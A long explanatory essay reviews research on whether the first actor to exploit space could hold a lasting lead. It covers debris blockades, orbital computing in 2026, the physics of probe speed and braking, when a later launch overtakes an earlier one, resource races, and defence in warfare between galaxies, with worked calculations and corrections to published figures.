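No country can make everything it needs, especially not advanced chips, so cutting off trade would hurt at first. Davidson supposes that output might fall to a third of its previous level everywhere. He doesn't think this would deter a government for long if its economy was about to start doubling every year, or even every week.

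Davidson takes imitation more seriously, because followers can copy what leaders discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century and as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with American methods for training AI models. He also expects American AI companies to compete to sell their systems abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, so the first generation of self-copying robots might be built mostly outside the United States. He concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, and he is unsure whether any government would make one.

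A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks secrets would become easier to keep. Once AIs do all the research in a data center, no human would know anything worth leaking, and no human spy could get a job there. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone, provided it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo. That last condition would be hard for a small nation to meet. The argument also covers only research secrets, and rivals could still buy a robot and take it apart.

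Davidson's essay leaves open whether a country with 60% of the world economy could grab more than 90% of the solar system. But even if each country got only a share of the Sun proportional to its economy, the division could matter forever. A country might reach 90% of world output because it was ahead in technology. On Earth alone, the others would catch up once it ran out of things to invent. But if it had claimed 90% of the Sun by then, they could match its technology and still never match its resources. This could happen without a winner-takes-all race, as long as the other countries left the claim alone.

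Davidson considers it less likely, though still plausible, that a single company could take the same route. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. He imagines the company acquiring $1 trillion of machinery that copies itself every month. In nine months this would grow to $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion of productive capital. He had estimated that doubling would take about a year in the period just after human-level AI. At that rate the same growth would take nine years, a long time for governments not to intervene. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible.

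### Blocking the way off Earth

Instead of outrunning its rivals, a first mover could try to keep them on the ground. Fin Moorhouse studied one way of doing so in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note that he describes as rough. The idea is to fill the space just above Earth with so many fragments that no rocket gets through. His model gives the chance that a rocket suffers a fatal collision as

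$$P = 1 - e^{-n\sigma vT}$$

Here $n$ is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic meter, $\sigma$ is the rocket's cross-sectional area, $v$ is the fragments' speed relative to the rocket, and $T$ is the time the rocket spends among them. The product $n\sigma vT$ is the expected number of fatal hits per launch.

Moorhouse assumes that the rocket has an area of 100 square meters and takes 500 seconds to cross the crowded zone between 250 and 1,250 kilometers up. He infers the density of fragments from the rate at which they already disable satellites. A typical satellite that couldn't dodge would last between 1,000 and 10,000 years before a fragment disabled it. The expected number of fatal hits on a departing rocket is then $5 \times 10^{-7}$, or one lost rocket per two million launches.

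He then considers Kessler syndrome, a runaway cascade in which collisions produce fragments that cause further collisions. In a deliberately severe case, the danger increases 500,000-fold, to 0.25 expected hits per launch. About 22% of rockets would be lost, and each successful launch would cost at least 28% more. This would be a nuisance for anyone trying to leave Earth but ruinous for satellites, which stay in the danger zone for years and would take around 100 fatal hits annually. An actor with valuable hardware in low orbit would therefore destroy its own property along with everyone else's if it triggered a cascade.

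An actor who wanted to stop launches would have to carry up debris, ideally grains about a millimeter across. Moorhouse estimates that 100 expected hits per launch would take about 60,000 tonnes, but his formula gives $5.8 \times 10^8$ kilograms, or nearly 600,000 tonnes. He also multiplies by the 1,000 kilometers the rocket travels, when the distance in the model should be relative speed times duration, or about 5,000 kilometers. Correcting both errors gives roughly 120,000 tonnes, twice his published figure. That is 60 times the payload the whole world launched in 2024, or about 800 flights of SpaceX's Starship at 150 tonnes each. This estimate assumes that every grain is deadly, and Moorhouse thinks the true requirement could be 10 to 1,000 times higher.

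If each rocket would take 100 fatal hits on average, sending more rockets is hopeless, because each one's chance of surviving is $e^{-100}$. Even with ten expected hits, it would take about 15,000 launches to have an even chance of getting at least one through. Armor works much better. If it stops 99 of every 100 hits, the expected number of fatal hits falls from 100 to one, and more than a third of the rockets survive. Armor has to improve only in proportion to the amount of debris, while the number of unprotected launches needed grows exponentially with it.

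The International Space Station already has such armor, called Whipple shields, in which a thin outer sheet shatters an incoming fragment and spreads the debris over a wider area of the wall behind it. Moorhouse calculates that with a 20-centimeter gap between the sheet and the wall, an aluminum wall less than a centimeter thick would stop a two-gram fragment moving at 10 kilometers a second. He estimates that this shielding would add about 10 tonnes to a rocket the size of SpaceX's Falcon 9. Without the outer sheet, the wall would have to be 4.6 centimeters thick and weigh about 75 tonnes, more than twice as much as the empty rocket. An attacker might find a material that doesn't shatter on the outer sheet, and Moorhouse says he knows little about whether one exists, but he still thinks it more likely than not that the rockets would escape.

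Even a temporary debris blockade could help a first mover. If swarms double every eight months, a five-year blockade would turn an equal start into a 99.5% share for the blockader. But millimeter-sized grains fall out of a 500-kilometer orbit within days to months, so the blockader would have to keep replacing them. It would also need a self-sufficient industry in space before the blockade began, and it would have to survive its rivals' response, which could include bombing its launch sites or rushing their own machines into space before debris blocked the way. Moorhouse asks why an actor strong enough to withstand all its rivals together wouldn't just take over Earth.

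A blockader on the Moon would be hard to reach, and rock needs less than a tenth as much energy to escape the Moon as to get from the ground into Earth orbit. But rock thrown from the Moon swings past Earth and back out again unless it brakes into a low orbit. Repeated passes through the upper atmosphere could slow it enough in three to six months, but loose grains can't steer, and nearly all of them would miss or burn up. The blockader would need guided vehicles to carry the rock, and would again be limited by how many it had.

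Moorhouse's calculations suggest that debris would be a poor way to shut others out of space. He didn't study sabotage of launch sites, attacks on rockets as they climb, or weapons in orbit, which he says could prove far more effective. His calculations are therefore little help in judging whether an actor with a thousand armed satellites could shut others out.

### What is in orbit in late 2026

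In Stone's scenario, the winner is an asteroid-mining company whose mines and machinery give it a five-year lead when it starts building collectors. So it matters who already has industry in space, where investment is now going into data centers. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) reports that SpaceX applied in January 2026 to fly a million satellites, 59 times the number then in orbit. The start-up Starcloud has applied to fly 88,000, and the American Astronomical Society (2026) has filed comments on that plan.

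The systems now in orbit are much smaller. In October a SpaceX rocket launched a Google test satellite carrying four of Google's AI chips. According to Newcomer's *The New Space Race*, it will answer simple requests to the Gemini model while researchers see how the chips hold up. Engadget's *Google signs deal with Blue Origin* (2026) reports that the satellite can run for only 15 minutes at a time. Google's first launch on a heavy rocket is due in early 2029, with satellites that each hold about as much computing as one data-center rack, according to Google's *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch*. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* notes that China has 12 working satellites in its Three-Body constellation and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model on them.

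Jewett (2026) reports in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* that Nvidia has worked with SpaceX to redesign its Vera Rubin computing platform for space. Another start-up, Cowboy Space, is planning a rocket that would carry five racks of Vera Rubin chips. The company's first satellite went up with Google's and is testing whether a laser can send solar power to Earth. Of these projects, the laser test comes closest to something a swarm would need, because the collectors in the Mercury plan have to beam their power across space.

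Cooling is a major obstacle to computing in orbit, because a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it away. One megawatt of computing needs about 1,200 square meters of panel, so a gigawatt, the size of a large data center on the ground, would need more than a square kilometer. Saxena also quotes Rick Ward, an executive at the orbital computing company OrbitsEdge, as saying that computing in orbit still costs far more than on Earth. Rockets are also in short supply. A Vulcan rocket failed on November 15 and destroyed 40 Amazon satellites, and Falcon 9 launches from Florida paused for at least six weeks in the autumn.

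If SpaceX launched all million satellites at 120 kilowatts each, they would supply 120 gigawatts, about 50 doublings short of a full swarm. Rivals could also slow the leader by cutting off its supplies, since every satellite would come from Earth. They couldn't do this to machines that supplied themselves.

Asteroid mining could remove that dependence, but it has hardly begun. Companies such as AstroForge and Karman+ have raised tens of millions of dollars for it. So far, only government science missions have brought back asteroid material. Japan's Hayabusa2 returned about five grams and NASA's OSIRIS-REx about 120.

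## Whether the first to leave is the first to arrive

An actor that had captured much of the Sun's output could use some of it to send self-replicating probes to other stars and galaxies. Leaving first would not guarantee arriving first, because a probe that leaves later may be faster. The value of a head start depends on how fast probes can go, which depends on how they accelerate and stop. Everything written about this is calculation, applying well-tested physics to machines that do not exist.

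### Getting up to speed and stopping again

A rocket has to accelerate its own fuel, so most designs keep the engine at the launch site. *Eternity in six hours* considers coilguns, which pull a projectile along a row of electromagnets, and lasers, which push on it with light. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half of the energy spent goes into the probe's motion. In *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), Beren Millidge, who warns readers that he is not a physicist, imagines a magnetic launcher hundreds of times longer than the distance from Earth to the Sun. Even at that length, a probe accelerating to 90% of light speed would feel hundreds of times Earth's gravity.

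Stopping is harder, since nobody has built a launcher at the other end. If the probe brakes with a rocket, its mass at launch follows from the relativistic rocket equation

$$m_0 = m_1 \exp\left(\frac{\operatorname{artanh} v}{u}\right)$$

where $m_1$ is the mass that finally arrives, $v$ is the cruising speed and $u$ is the speed of the exhaust, both as fractions of light speed. For a fission rocket $u$ is only about 0.04. A fission rocket that had to stop 30 grams from 99% of light speed would weigh more than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore give each kind of engine a speed it can manage, and add a fourth option in which the probe has no braking rocket and cosmic expansion slows it down. Their totals below are for a machine that weighs 30 grams on arrival. The last column is how long a complete Dyson swarm would need to collect the energy for all the launches, if it turned a third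 of the sunlight into power.

| Braking | Launch speed | Mass per probe | Galaxies in reach | Probes launched | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes |

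The six hours in the paper's title come from the fusion row. The 30-gram payload has to include an AI and arms for handling rock. Armstrong and Sandberg defend that figure by pointing out that the smallest acorns weigh a gram and still grow into trees. The comparison has the same weakness as Olson's comparison with insects, because an acorn grows in soil that other organisms have prepared. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from Freitas's 1980 design, and at that weight the six hours become 11,400 years. The two weights differ by a factor of 17 million, which shows how little anyone knows about the payload. Even 11,400 years is short compared with the billions of years that the trips take.

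The other worry is dust, because at 99% of light speed a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the probe folds itself into a cross-section of one square centimeter and flies without a shield. They calculate that about one in 31 would survive the trip to the farthest galaxies, and they launch 40 at each galaxy to guarantee that one arrives. But if each probe has a 1 in 31 chance, at least one of the 40 gets through only 73% of the time. Raising that to 99% would take about 140 probes, which more than triples the energy needed but still leaves it small.

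Millidge expects a much heavier craft, a long needle with 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and other equipment for each tonne of payload, and he would launch 100 or 1,000 at every galaxy. Sending a trillion 50-tonne probes at 90% of light speed would take about half a year of the Sun's total output, so energy would hardly be the obstacle. The harder problem is building electronics that still work after billions of years of radiation. Millidge can only assume that a probe able to build an industry from rock could also repair itself on the way.

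He also describes a way to brake without fuel. Superconducting coils would create a magnetic field many kilometers wide around the probe, which would push against the thin gas it passed through. This works well close to light speed but poorly at low speeds, so the probe would have to switch to an engine at the end. Armstrong and Sandberg knew of the idea but left it out to keep their assumptions conservative. If it works, heavy probes can travel at speeds that would otherwise require antimatter.

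### How far they can reach

Even in empty space, a coasting probe passes each galaxy more slowly than the last, because more distant galaxies recede faster from its starting point. This reduces the braking it needs to do on arrival, but it also means that a moderate loss of launch speed causes a severe loss of reach. The table combines figures from *Eternity in six hours* with the limit for light used in *Space races* (Sandberg 2018). All distances are present-day distances.

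| Launch speed | Farthest reach | Share of the volume that light can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 billion light years | 2% |
| 80% | 7.6 billion | 12% |
| 99% | 13.3 billion | 65% |
| Light | 15.4 billion | 100% |

Millidge cubes the speed, which gives 97% of the volume for a probe at 99% of light speed. This is right only if the probe keeps up its speed relative to the galaxies around it. Sandberg considers a probe that comes closer to this by stopping every billion years to gather local resources and launch a successor. At half of light speed, these stops extend the reach by 86%, which would raise the share in the table from 2% to 12%. At 80% of light speed, they extend it by 60%, which would raise the share from 12% to 50%.

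The reachability horizon is the farthest distance that light leaving now could ever reach. Olson's figure of 16 billion light years differs from Sandberg's because the two use slightly different values for the expansion of the universe. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the horizon at a redshift of about 1.8, which means that light from galaxies there reaches us at 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most galaxies in the Hubble telescope's famous long-exposure images are already beyond the horizon, although we can still see them as they once were.

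In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) uses the term "affectable universe" for the part of the universe that we can still influence. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, or 5% of those we can observe. His count is several times Armstrong and Sandberg's, mainly because they counted only bright galaxies.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, estimates that the affectable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion per year. A probe that leaves a year later, at nearly the speed of light, can cover one light year less, measured in today's distances. The radius is about 16 billion light years, and volume scales with the cube of the radius, so the yearly loss is about three parts in 16 billion. With 20 billion galaxies, about four move out of reach each year. A civilization that thought for a million years before launching anything would lose about 0.02 percent of the affectable universe.

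A civilization therefore has little reason to hurry unless it has rivals. If it does, a ten-year delay could let them take far more space than cosmic expansion would put out of its reach in a million years.

### Where a later ship catches up

Suppose that one ship leaves at speed $v_1$ and another leaves the same place $T$ years later at a higher speed $v_2$, with both speeds as fractions of light speed. After $t$ years the first is $v_1t$ light years out, and the second is $v_2(t-T)$ light years out. These are equal when $t = v_2T/(v_2-v_1)$, so the second ship catches up at a distance of

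$$d = \frac{T\,v_1v_2}{v_2-v_1}$$

light years. The first ship to leave gets to everything nearer than $d$ first, and the faster ship gets to everything beyond it. With a head start of 100 years, the distances are as follows.

| First ship | Later ship | Later ship catches up at |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 20% | 20 light years |
| 50% | 90% | 113 light years |
| 80% | 99% | 417 light years |
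| 99% | 99.9% | 11,000 light years |
| 99.9% | almost 100% | 100,000 light years |

If both sides sent fleets in every direction, the early fleet in the second row would keep only a sphere with a radius of 113 light years. That sphere holds about 24,000 star systems, at the density Sandberg uses for our neighborhood, and the Galaxy has more than a hundred billion, so the later fleet would take nearly everything. In the fourth row, the early fleet keeps only about a twentieth of the Galaxy's disc, and in the last row it keeps almost the whole Galaxy.

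Since nothing travels faster than light, a ship that leaves $T$ years before its rivals at a fraction $v_1$ of light speed can't be overtaken within $Tv_1/(1-v_1)$ light years, whatever they invent. With a century's lead, a ship travelling faster than about 4% of light speed will reach the nearest star first. At that speed, the trip to a star 1,000 light years away takes 25,000 years, so a slightly faster rival could make up the century and arrive first.

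The formula assumes that the leader never improves. But its first settlements could build faster ships and launch them from much farther out, or try to stop the rival's ships from passing. The formula also ignores cosmic expansion, which is reasonable within a galaxy. Over billions of light years, a coasting ship loses speed, and slower ships lose proportionally more, so the late but fast ship would do somewhat better than the formula implies.

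### When it pays to wait

In A. E. van Vogt's story "Far Centaurus" (1944), a crew travels for 500 years to Alpha Centauri and finds people already living there, because others left later in faster ships. A crew that foresaw this would have waited at home. Andrew Kennedy worked out how long such a crew should wait, using what he calls the wait calculation. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller 2017) restates and extends this calculation.

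If the trip would take $\tau_0$ years with today's technology and speeds double every $h$ years, then someone who waits $t$ years before leaving arrives after a total of

$$t + \tau_0\,2^{-t/h}$$

years. Waiting adds a year for every year but shortens the trip. The total is smallest when one more year of waiting would shorten the trip by exactly a year, which happens when the trip has come down to $h/\ln 2$ years, or about $1.44h$. Kennedy assumed that speeds grow by 1.4% a year. He found that the earliest possible arrival at Barnard's star, six light years away, was 712 years after 2006.

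Heller thinks speeds grow much faster than this. He calculates growth of 4.72% a year, or a doubling every 15 years, from a steam locomotive of 1804 (about a meter per second) to the Voyager 1 spacecraft (17 kilometers per second). At that rate, a ship facing a century-long trip with current technology would arrive soonest by waiting 33 years and then traveling for 22, a total of 55. Once a trip would take less than about 22 years, waiting no longer leads to an earlier arrival. For Alpha Centauri this happens at 19.6% of light speed, close to the 20% planned by Breakthrough Starshot, a project to push gram-sized sails with lasers. Those sails would fly past without stopping, so they could not claim anything.

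A speed trend fitted to a locomotive and a spacecraft is weak evidence about starships, and Heller does not claim that the growth will continue. But his rule also applies at other growth rates. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests it might, the doubling time would fall to 1.5 years, and under the rule it would be best to wait until the trip took 2.2 years. Even light takes 4.2 years to reach the nearest star, so everyone would do better to wait until speeds came close to their physical limit and had almost stopped improving. After that, all ships would travel at nearly the same speed, and the order of departure would matter again.

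More distant targets justify longer waits. Sandberg rearranges the overtaking formula to show when a delay of $T$ years pays off for a target at distance $L$:

$$L\left(\frac{1}{v_1}-\frac{1}{v_2}\right) > T$$

For a galaxy a billion light years away, delaying launch by a year is worthwhile if it raises the speed by a billionth of the speed of light. He infers that rational competitors might all wait until their technology has reached the limits set by physics.

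There are two reasons to doubt that groups would wait for faster probes. If probes take as few resources as *Eternity in six hours* estimates, a group can send slow ones now and faster ones later. The slow ones would reach the nearest stars first and could then obstruct everyone who came later. And a group that expects to be weaker than its rivals at technological maturity has nothing to gain by waiting. Sandberg thinks such a group might prefer to launch early and in secret.

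### Launching slowly on purpose

By the same arithmetic, a civilization that launches a probe at less than its top speed can later send a faster one with different instructions to overtake it. A commenter in an online discussion of intergalactic travel proposed doing this deliberately, in case people's moral views changed after the launch.

The inequality above gives the time left to launch a faster probe that would arrive before the first. Suppose a civilization that can reach 99% of light speed sends a probe to Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, at only 90%. For about 250,000 years, it could still send a replacement that would get there first, so during that time the original launch has not settled who or what will control Andromeda. If the first probe leaves at 99% and the top speed is 99.9%, the civilization has about 23,000 years.

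These periods are exactly as long as the delay they cause. The slow probe reaches Andromeda 250,000 years later than a fast one would have, and a fast probe launched after 250,000 years of thought would arrive at the same time. The advantage of the slow launch over waiting is that Andromeda still gets settled, though according to the old goals, if the civilization destroys itself in the meantime. Another commenter preferred that to nothing, and would rather have a galaxy full of ancient Greek morality than one that the Greeks allowed to pass over the horizon.

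The delay matters little for nearby galaxies, but a slow probe may never reach distant ones. A civilization that launched all its probes at 80% of light speed instead of 99% would lose more than four fifths of the volume it could have reached, according to the figures in the earlier table.

Sending new orders by radio would take fewer resources. A signal travels faster than any ship, so there is even more time to send one, about 278,000 years in the Andromeda example. But this works only if the probe obeys new orders after a very long silence, and such a probe might also obey forged ones. Sending a faster ship avoids that danger, but the newcomer must then dispose of the old probe when it arrives or persuade it to leave.

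While a civilization could still replace its own probe, a rival with the same top speed could use the delay to reach Andromeda first. Launching slowly therefore suits only a civilization that has no rivals or has a firm agreement with them.

### What greater resources buy

Sandberg's *Space races* is the most direct treatment of who would win. It considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time and each try to claim as much of the universe as possible.

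Sandberg's assumptions are generous. Both groups have mature technology, can turn matter into energy perfectly, and can predict where distant galaxies will be, so their probes need only small corrections on the way. He also assumes that nobody takes a claimed region from its owner, because the owner could destroy everything in it by turning it into energy, leaving the invader with a loss. Olson made the same assumption about ownership. Sandberg at least gives a reason for it, but the reason fails against an invader who wants something other than resources.

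Suppose that a group has a total mass $R$ to spend. It builds $N$ probes of mass $m$ and turns everything left over into energy. Physicists describe speeds close to that of light by the Lorentz factor, $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{1-v^2}$, and the energy of a moving probe is $(\gamma-1)mc^2$. The energy available is $(R-Nm)c^2$, so

$$(\gamma - 1)Nm = R - Nm \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \gamma = \frac{R}{Nm}$$

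A group that puts half of its mass into probes and uses the rest for energy can launch them at 87% of light speed. If it puts only a tenth into probes, they reach 99.5%. The fastest plan for settling a whole sphere of space, with every probe arriving at the same moment, puts about 27% of the mass into probes.

In a race, therefore, the richer group sends probes of the same mass to the same places with a higher $\gamma$ and arrives first everywhere. The poorer group can respond by sending fewer probes at higher speed to win at least a few good targets. But if the richer group can see this, it can do the same and win those too, so the group with more resources, as Sandberg puts it, completely preempts the other. The poorer group might still win some targets by keeping its plans secret or choosing its targets at random.

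Sandberg does not calculate how large a head start these extra resources would cancel, but his formula makes the calculation easy because doubling $R$ doubles $\gamma$. In the table, one group has twice the resources of the other, and both cross the 100,000 light years of the Milky Way.

| Speed of the poorer group | Speed of the richer group | Head start that the richer group can make up |
|---|---|---|
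| 86.6% of light speed ($\gamma = 2$) | 96.8% ($\gamma = 4$) | 12,000 years |
| 98.0% ($\gamma = 5$) | 99.5% ($\gamma = 10$) | 1,600 years |
| 99.87% ($\gamma = 20$) | 99.97% ($\gamma = 40$) | 94 years |

As both groups get richer, the difference in their wealth matters less and who left first matters more. For a star 100 light years away, the gap in the last row shrinks to about a month. A group that launched at $\gamma = 20$, ten years before a rival twice as rich, would stay ahead for more than 10,000 light years. Sandberg's rule that resources decide the race therefore depends heavily on the two groups starting at the same time.

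In our solar system the two advantages would probably go together, because whoever finished a Dyson swarm first would have more energy and could also launch sooner. The order of departure really matters only when a weaker group leaves early, perhaps while the stronger one is still building.

### Speed limits and detours

Dust sets a limit that no amount of energy removes. Sandberg assumes that a collision destroys a probe if it releases more energy than the bonds holding the whole probe together, about 66 million joules per kilogram for diamond. If $k$ is that figure and $m_{dust}$ is the mass of the largest grain the probe is likely to hit, the probe has to keep below

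$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{km}{m_{dust}c^2}$$

For a grain of 2.5 micrograms, which Sandberg considers a plausible common hazard, a one-kilogram probe should not exceed 63% of light speed. A ten-kilogram probe could travel at 97%, and a 100-kilogram probe at 99.95%. The one-kilogram limit conflicts with *Eternity in six hours*, which has probes of that mass travelling at 99%, though the earlier paper was concerned with the emptier space between galaxies. Sandberg adds that estimates of the number of large grains vary widely.

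Interstellar gas is a further problem for very fast probes. At 87% of light speed, it hits the front of the probe like a beam of protons and delivers 46 kilowatts per square meter, over 30 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. A thick shield could withstand this heating. A compact probe would melt at some higher speed, but a long, thin one could go considerably faster before melting.

Once both groups have reached the speed limit, extra energy no longer makes anyone's probes arrive sooner. Who arrives first then depends on whose probes happen to survive the trip, and a group might send some that will very likely fail, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets. The richer group can launch more probes, but the poorer one now sometimes arrives first.

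A group with fewer resources might also win by taking a detour. In Sandberg's example, one group holds 80% of a solar system's resources and heads straight for a target 200 light years away at 83% of light speed, which takes 240 years. The other group can reach only 55% of light speed, so the direct trip would take it 361 years. If it first spreads to nearby stars and then uses their resources for a faster trip to the target, it can arrive after 214 years. To beat the first group, it has to gather resources for between seven and 40 years.

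This example leaves out the time needed to turn a new star system into a power source, which Sandberg mentions could undermine the argument. He and Armstrong had estimated that time at about 40 years. If the second group gathers for around 13 years and then spends 40 building, it arrives after more than 250 years and loses. With the same delay, the detour wins only for targets beyond roughly 260 light years. For distant galaxies, 40 years is negligible, and a group that stops to gather resources nearby should beat one that doesn't. Sandberg says the first group made a serious mistake by not stopping too.

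A group can make its lead permanent without fighting by settling galaxies beyond the other group's reachability horizon, where the other can never follow, however fast its ships are. Sandberg notes that the slower group can do this too if it has a big enough head start in time or distance.

A rival that launched a few centuries late would lose almost nothing to the horizon, but one that stayed at home for billions of years would be unable to reach much of the universe. If two groups leave the same planet 1,000 years apart and both travel at almost the speed of light, the first can reach a shell of space 1,000 light years thick that the second cannot. That shell is about one part in five million of the reachable volume. By contrast, a group that already holds a galaxy three billion light years away can reach three billion light years farther in that direction than a rival that starts from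 home at that moment.

### Whether a race would burn the prize

Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) describes how competition for speed, carried far enough, could consume the resources that everyone is competing for. In his model, as Sandberg summarizes it, settlers move in many short hops, and each generation faces pressure to use more of what it finds on the next hop. Settlers who burn a star system's resources for speed reach the next system before those who stop to enjoy the first, and their descendants inherit the habit, so after enough generations the settlers at the frontier are the ones who burn the most.

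The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed a related worry in a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He separates two problems that people often confuse. In the first, everyone races and ends up worse off, and everyone would prefer an agreement to slow down. Such an agreement is hard to arrange, but nobody opposes it. In the second, some competitors have what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values, meaning they want only to grow and consume as fast as possible.

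An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips needs resources to make them, so it doesn't want to see galaxies wasted, and other groups can bargain with it on that basis. They can also copy its strategy until the end and then build what they like instead of paperclips. Neither approach would work against locusts, which Carlsmith imagines burning an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for some other purpose could not copy this without giving up the purpose, and the locusts would have no reason to agree to stop. Carlsmith adds that how serious the problem is depends on the physics of space settlement, in which he claims no expertise.

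The physics of probe speed is fairly reassuring. For each speed, the table shows the energy needed to launch a probe of fixed mass, relative to a launch at 90% of light speed, and how long after a light signal the probe would finish crossing the Galaxy.

| Speed | Energy needed | Arrives after light by |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of light speed | 1 | 11,000 years |
| 99% | 4.7 | 1,000 years |
| 99.9% | 17 | 100 years |
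| 99.99% | 54 | 10 years |

Each step takes more than three times as much energy as the last and saves about a tenth as many years. Carlsmith's 1% boost is the step from 99% to 99.99% of light speed. Launching a one-tonne probe at the higher speed takes about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 17 millionths of a second, so a locust that only wanted a fast probe would have no use for a whole galaxy's energy. Sandberg makes the same point about far more extreme speeds. A group would need to harvest a region only 464 times wider to raise $\gamma$ from 2 to 100 million, where even the faint background radiation of space becomes a hazard.

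Another weakness of Hanson's claim, raised by a commenter in an online discussion, is that his papers never estimate what fraction of the resources the race would destroy. It could be less than a millionth, because settlers might use up most of the starlight emitted during the race, which is a tiny part of what the stars will ever produce. The commenter, whom another participant calls only "Toby" and who is very probably Toby Ord, used to think Hanson was probably right and now puts the chance at about 30%. He also doubts that wasteful habits would have time to evolve, since probes could reach every star in the Galaxy in one or two hops. Many short hops are more plausible between galaxies, so selection could have more effect there.

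Even if speed is cheap, settlers could still waste resources by sending more and more ships. In the same discussion, someone proposes a simple model in which two players each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one. Each spends some of its half, $c_A$ or $c_B$, and wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to its spending. Player A ends up with

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - c_A\right) + \frac{c_A}{c_A + c_B}$$

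Each player does best by spending a quarter of a galaxy, half of what it owns. They then split the second galaxy evenly, as they would have if both had spent the same tiny amount.

The model assumes the disputed claim that extra spending always wins a larger share. The claim doesn't hold for speed, because of the diminishing returns shown in the table. It might hold for the number of ships, and Sandberg allows for this when he says that burning a great deal makes sense for a group that is buying lottery tickets at the speed limit. But one surviving probe is enough to settle a galaxy, so extra ships soon stop improving the odds of being first. Beyond that point, they would help only if later arrivals could take the galaxy from those already there. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident this won't happen, because defenders have the advantage in space, and their confidence surprises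 him.

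## Whether the first occupant could keep out a later arrival

The confidence that surprised Carlsmith rests on very little literature, mainly a blog post, a podcast episode about the post, a few critiques and some forum comments. The first-mover argument depends on that confidence being justified, because an occupant that can't defend a region with modest resources keeps it only until someone stronger arrives. Nobody has fought a war between stars, so the evidence consists of calculations from known physics and people's judgments about what the calculations leave out.

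### Two galaxies at war

In the blog post *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), Beren Millidge imagines two civilizations of roughly equal strength, one in the Milky Way and the other in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Each can use the energy of its whole galaxy, neither has any useful technology left to invent, and nothing travels faster than light.

An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and a beam fired now takes another 2.5 million years to get here. When it hits, the attacker's information is 5 million years out of date. The beam gives no warning, because the first light to reach the defender is the beam itself. A projectile does give some. At a fraction $v$ of light speed it needs $d/v$ years to cover $d$ light years, while the flash of its launch needs only $d$ years, so the warning lasts at most

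$$d\left(\frac{1}{v}-1\right)$$

years. For Andromeda and a projectile at 90% of light speed, that is about 280,000 years, slightly more than the 250,000 that Millidge gives. The delays shrink quickly at shorter distances.

| Distance | Age of the information when a beam hits | Longest warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun to Neptune | 8 hours | 27 minutes | 2 minutes |
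| Sun to the nearest star | 8.4 years | 5.6 months | 2 weeks |
| 100 light years | 200 years | 11 years | 1 year |
| Milky Way to Andromeda | 5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

Millidge's attacker combines lasers from all over its galaxy into a beam of $10^{35}$ watts, which he says would vaporize Earth in 10 microseconds. Pulling Earth apart against its own gravity takes about $2 \times 10^{32}$ joules, so the beam would need about two milliseconds, still too little time for anyone on Earth to escape.

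Focusing the beam is more of a problem. Light spreads as it travels, and a laser array of width $D$ makes a spot with a radius of at least

$$r = 1.22\,\frac{\lambda L}{D}$$

at distance $L$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. The table uses infrared light with a wavelength of one micron.

| Width of the array | Radius of the spot at the nearest star | At Andromeda's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 48,000 km | 29 billion km |
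| 1,000 km | 48 km | 29 million km |
| 100 million km | half a meter | 290 km |

To hit a target a few hundred kilometers across in another galaxy, an array would have to be about two thirds as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun. Millidge's estimate of thousands of kilometers is far too small. A similar size to the correct one follows from his own correct calculation that a telescope would have to be 100 times as wide as the Earth-Sun distance to resolve one kilometer in Andromeda. A Dyson swarm has room for such an array, but the array's parts would have to stay aligned to within a fraction of a micron, and nobody knows whether anyone could do that.

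Two critiques err in the opposite direction. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous review of Millidge's post, puts the necessary width at $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ meters, at least a thousand times more than its own formula gives. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) concludes that beams work between stars but not between galaxies, because a one-kilometer array would make a spot three light years wide. The correct width is a thousand times smaller, which makes the beam a million times more intense. The same essay calculates that a beam with the greatest power the Milky Way's central black hole could sustain would arrive only 67 times as bright as sunlight, but with the correct spot size it would be 67 million times as bright.

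Poor focus would also matter less than either critic suggests. Millidge's beam would deliver enough energy in about half a day to pull Earth apart, even from an array 1,000 kilometers wide.

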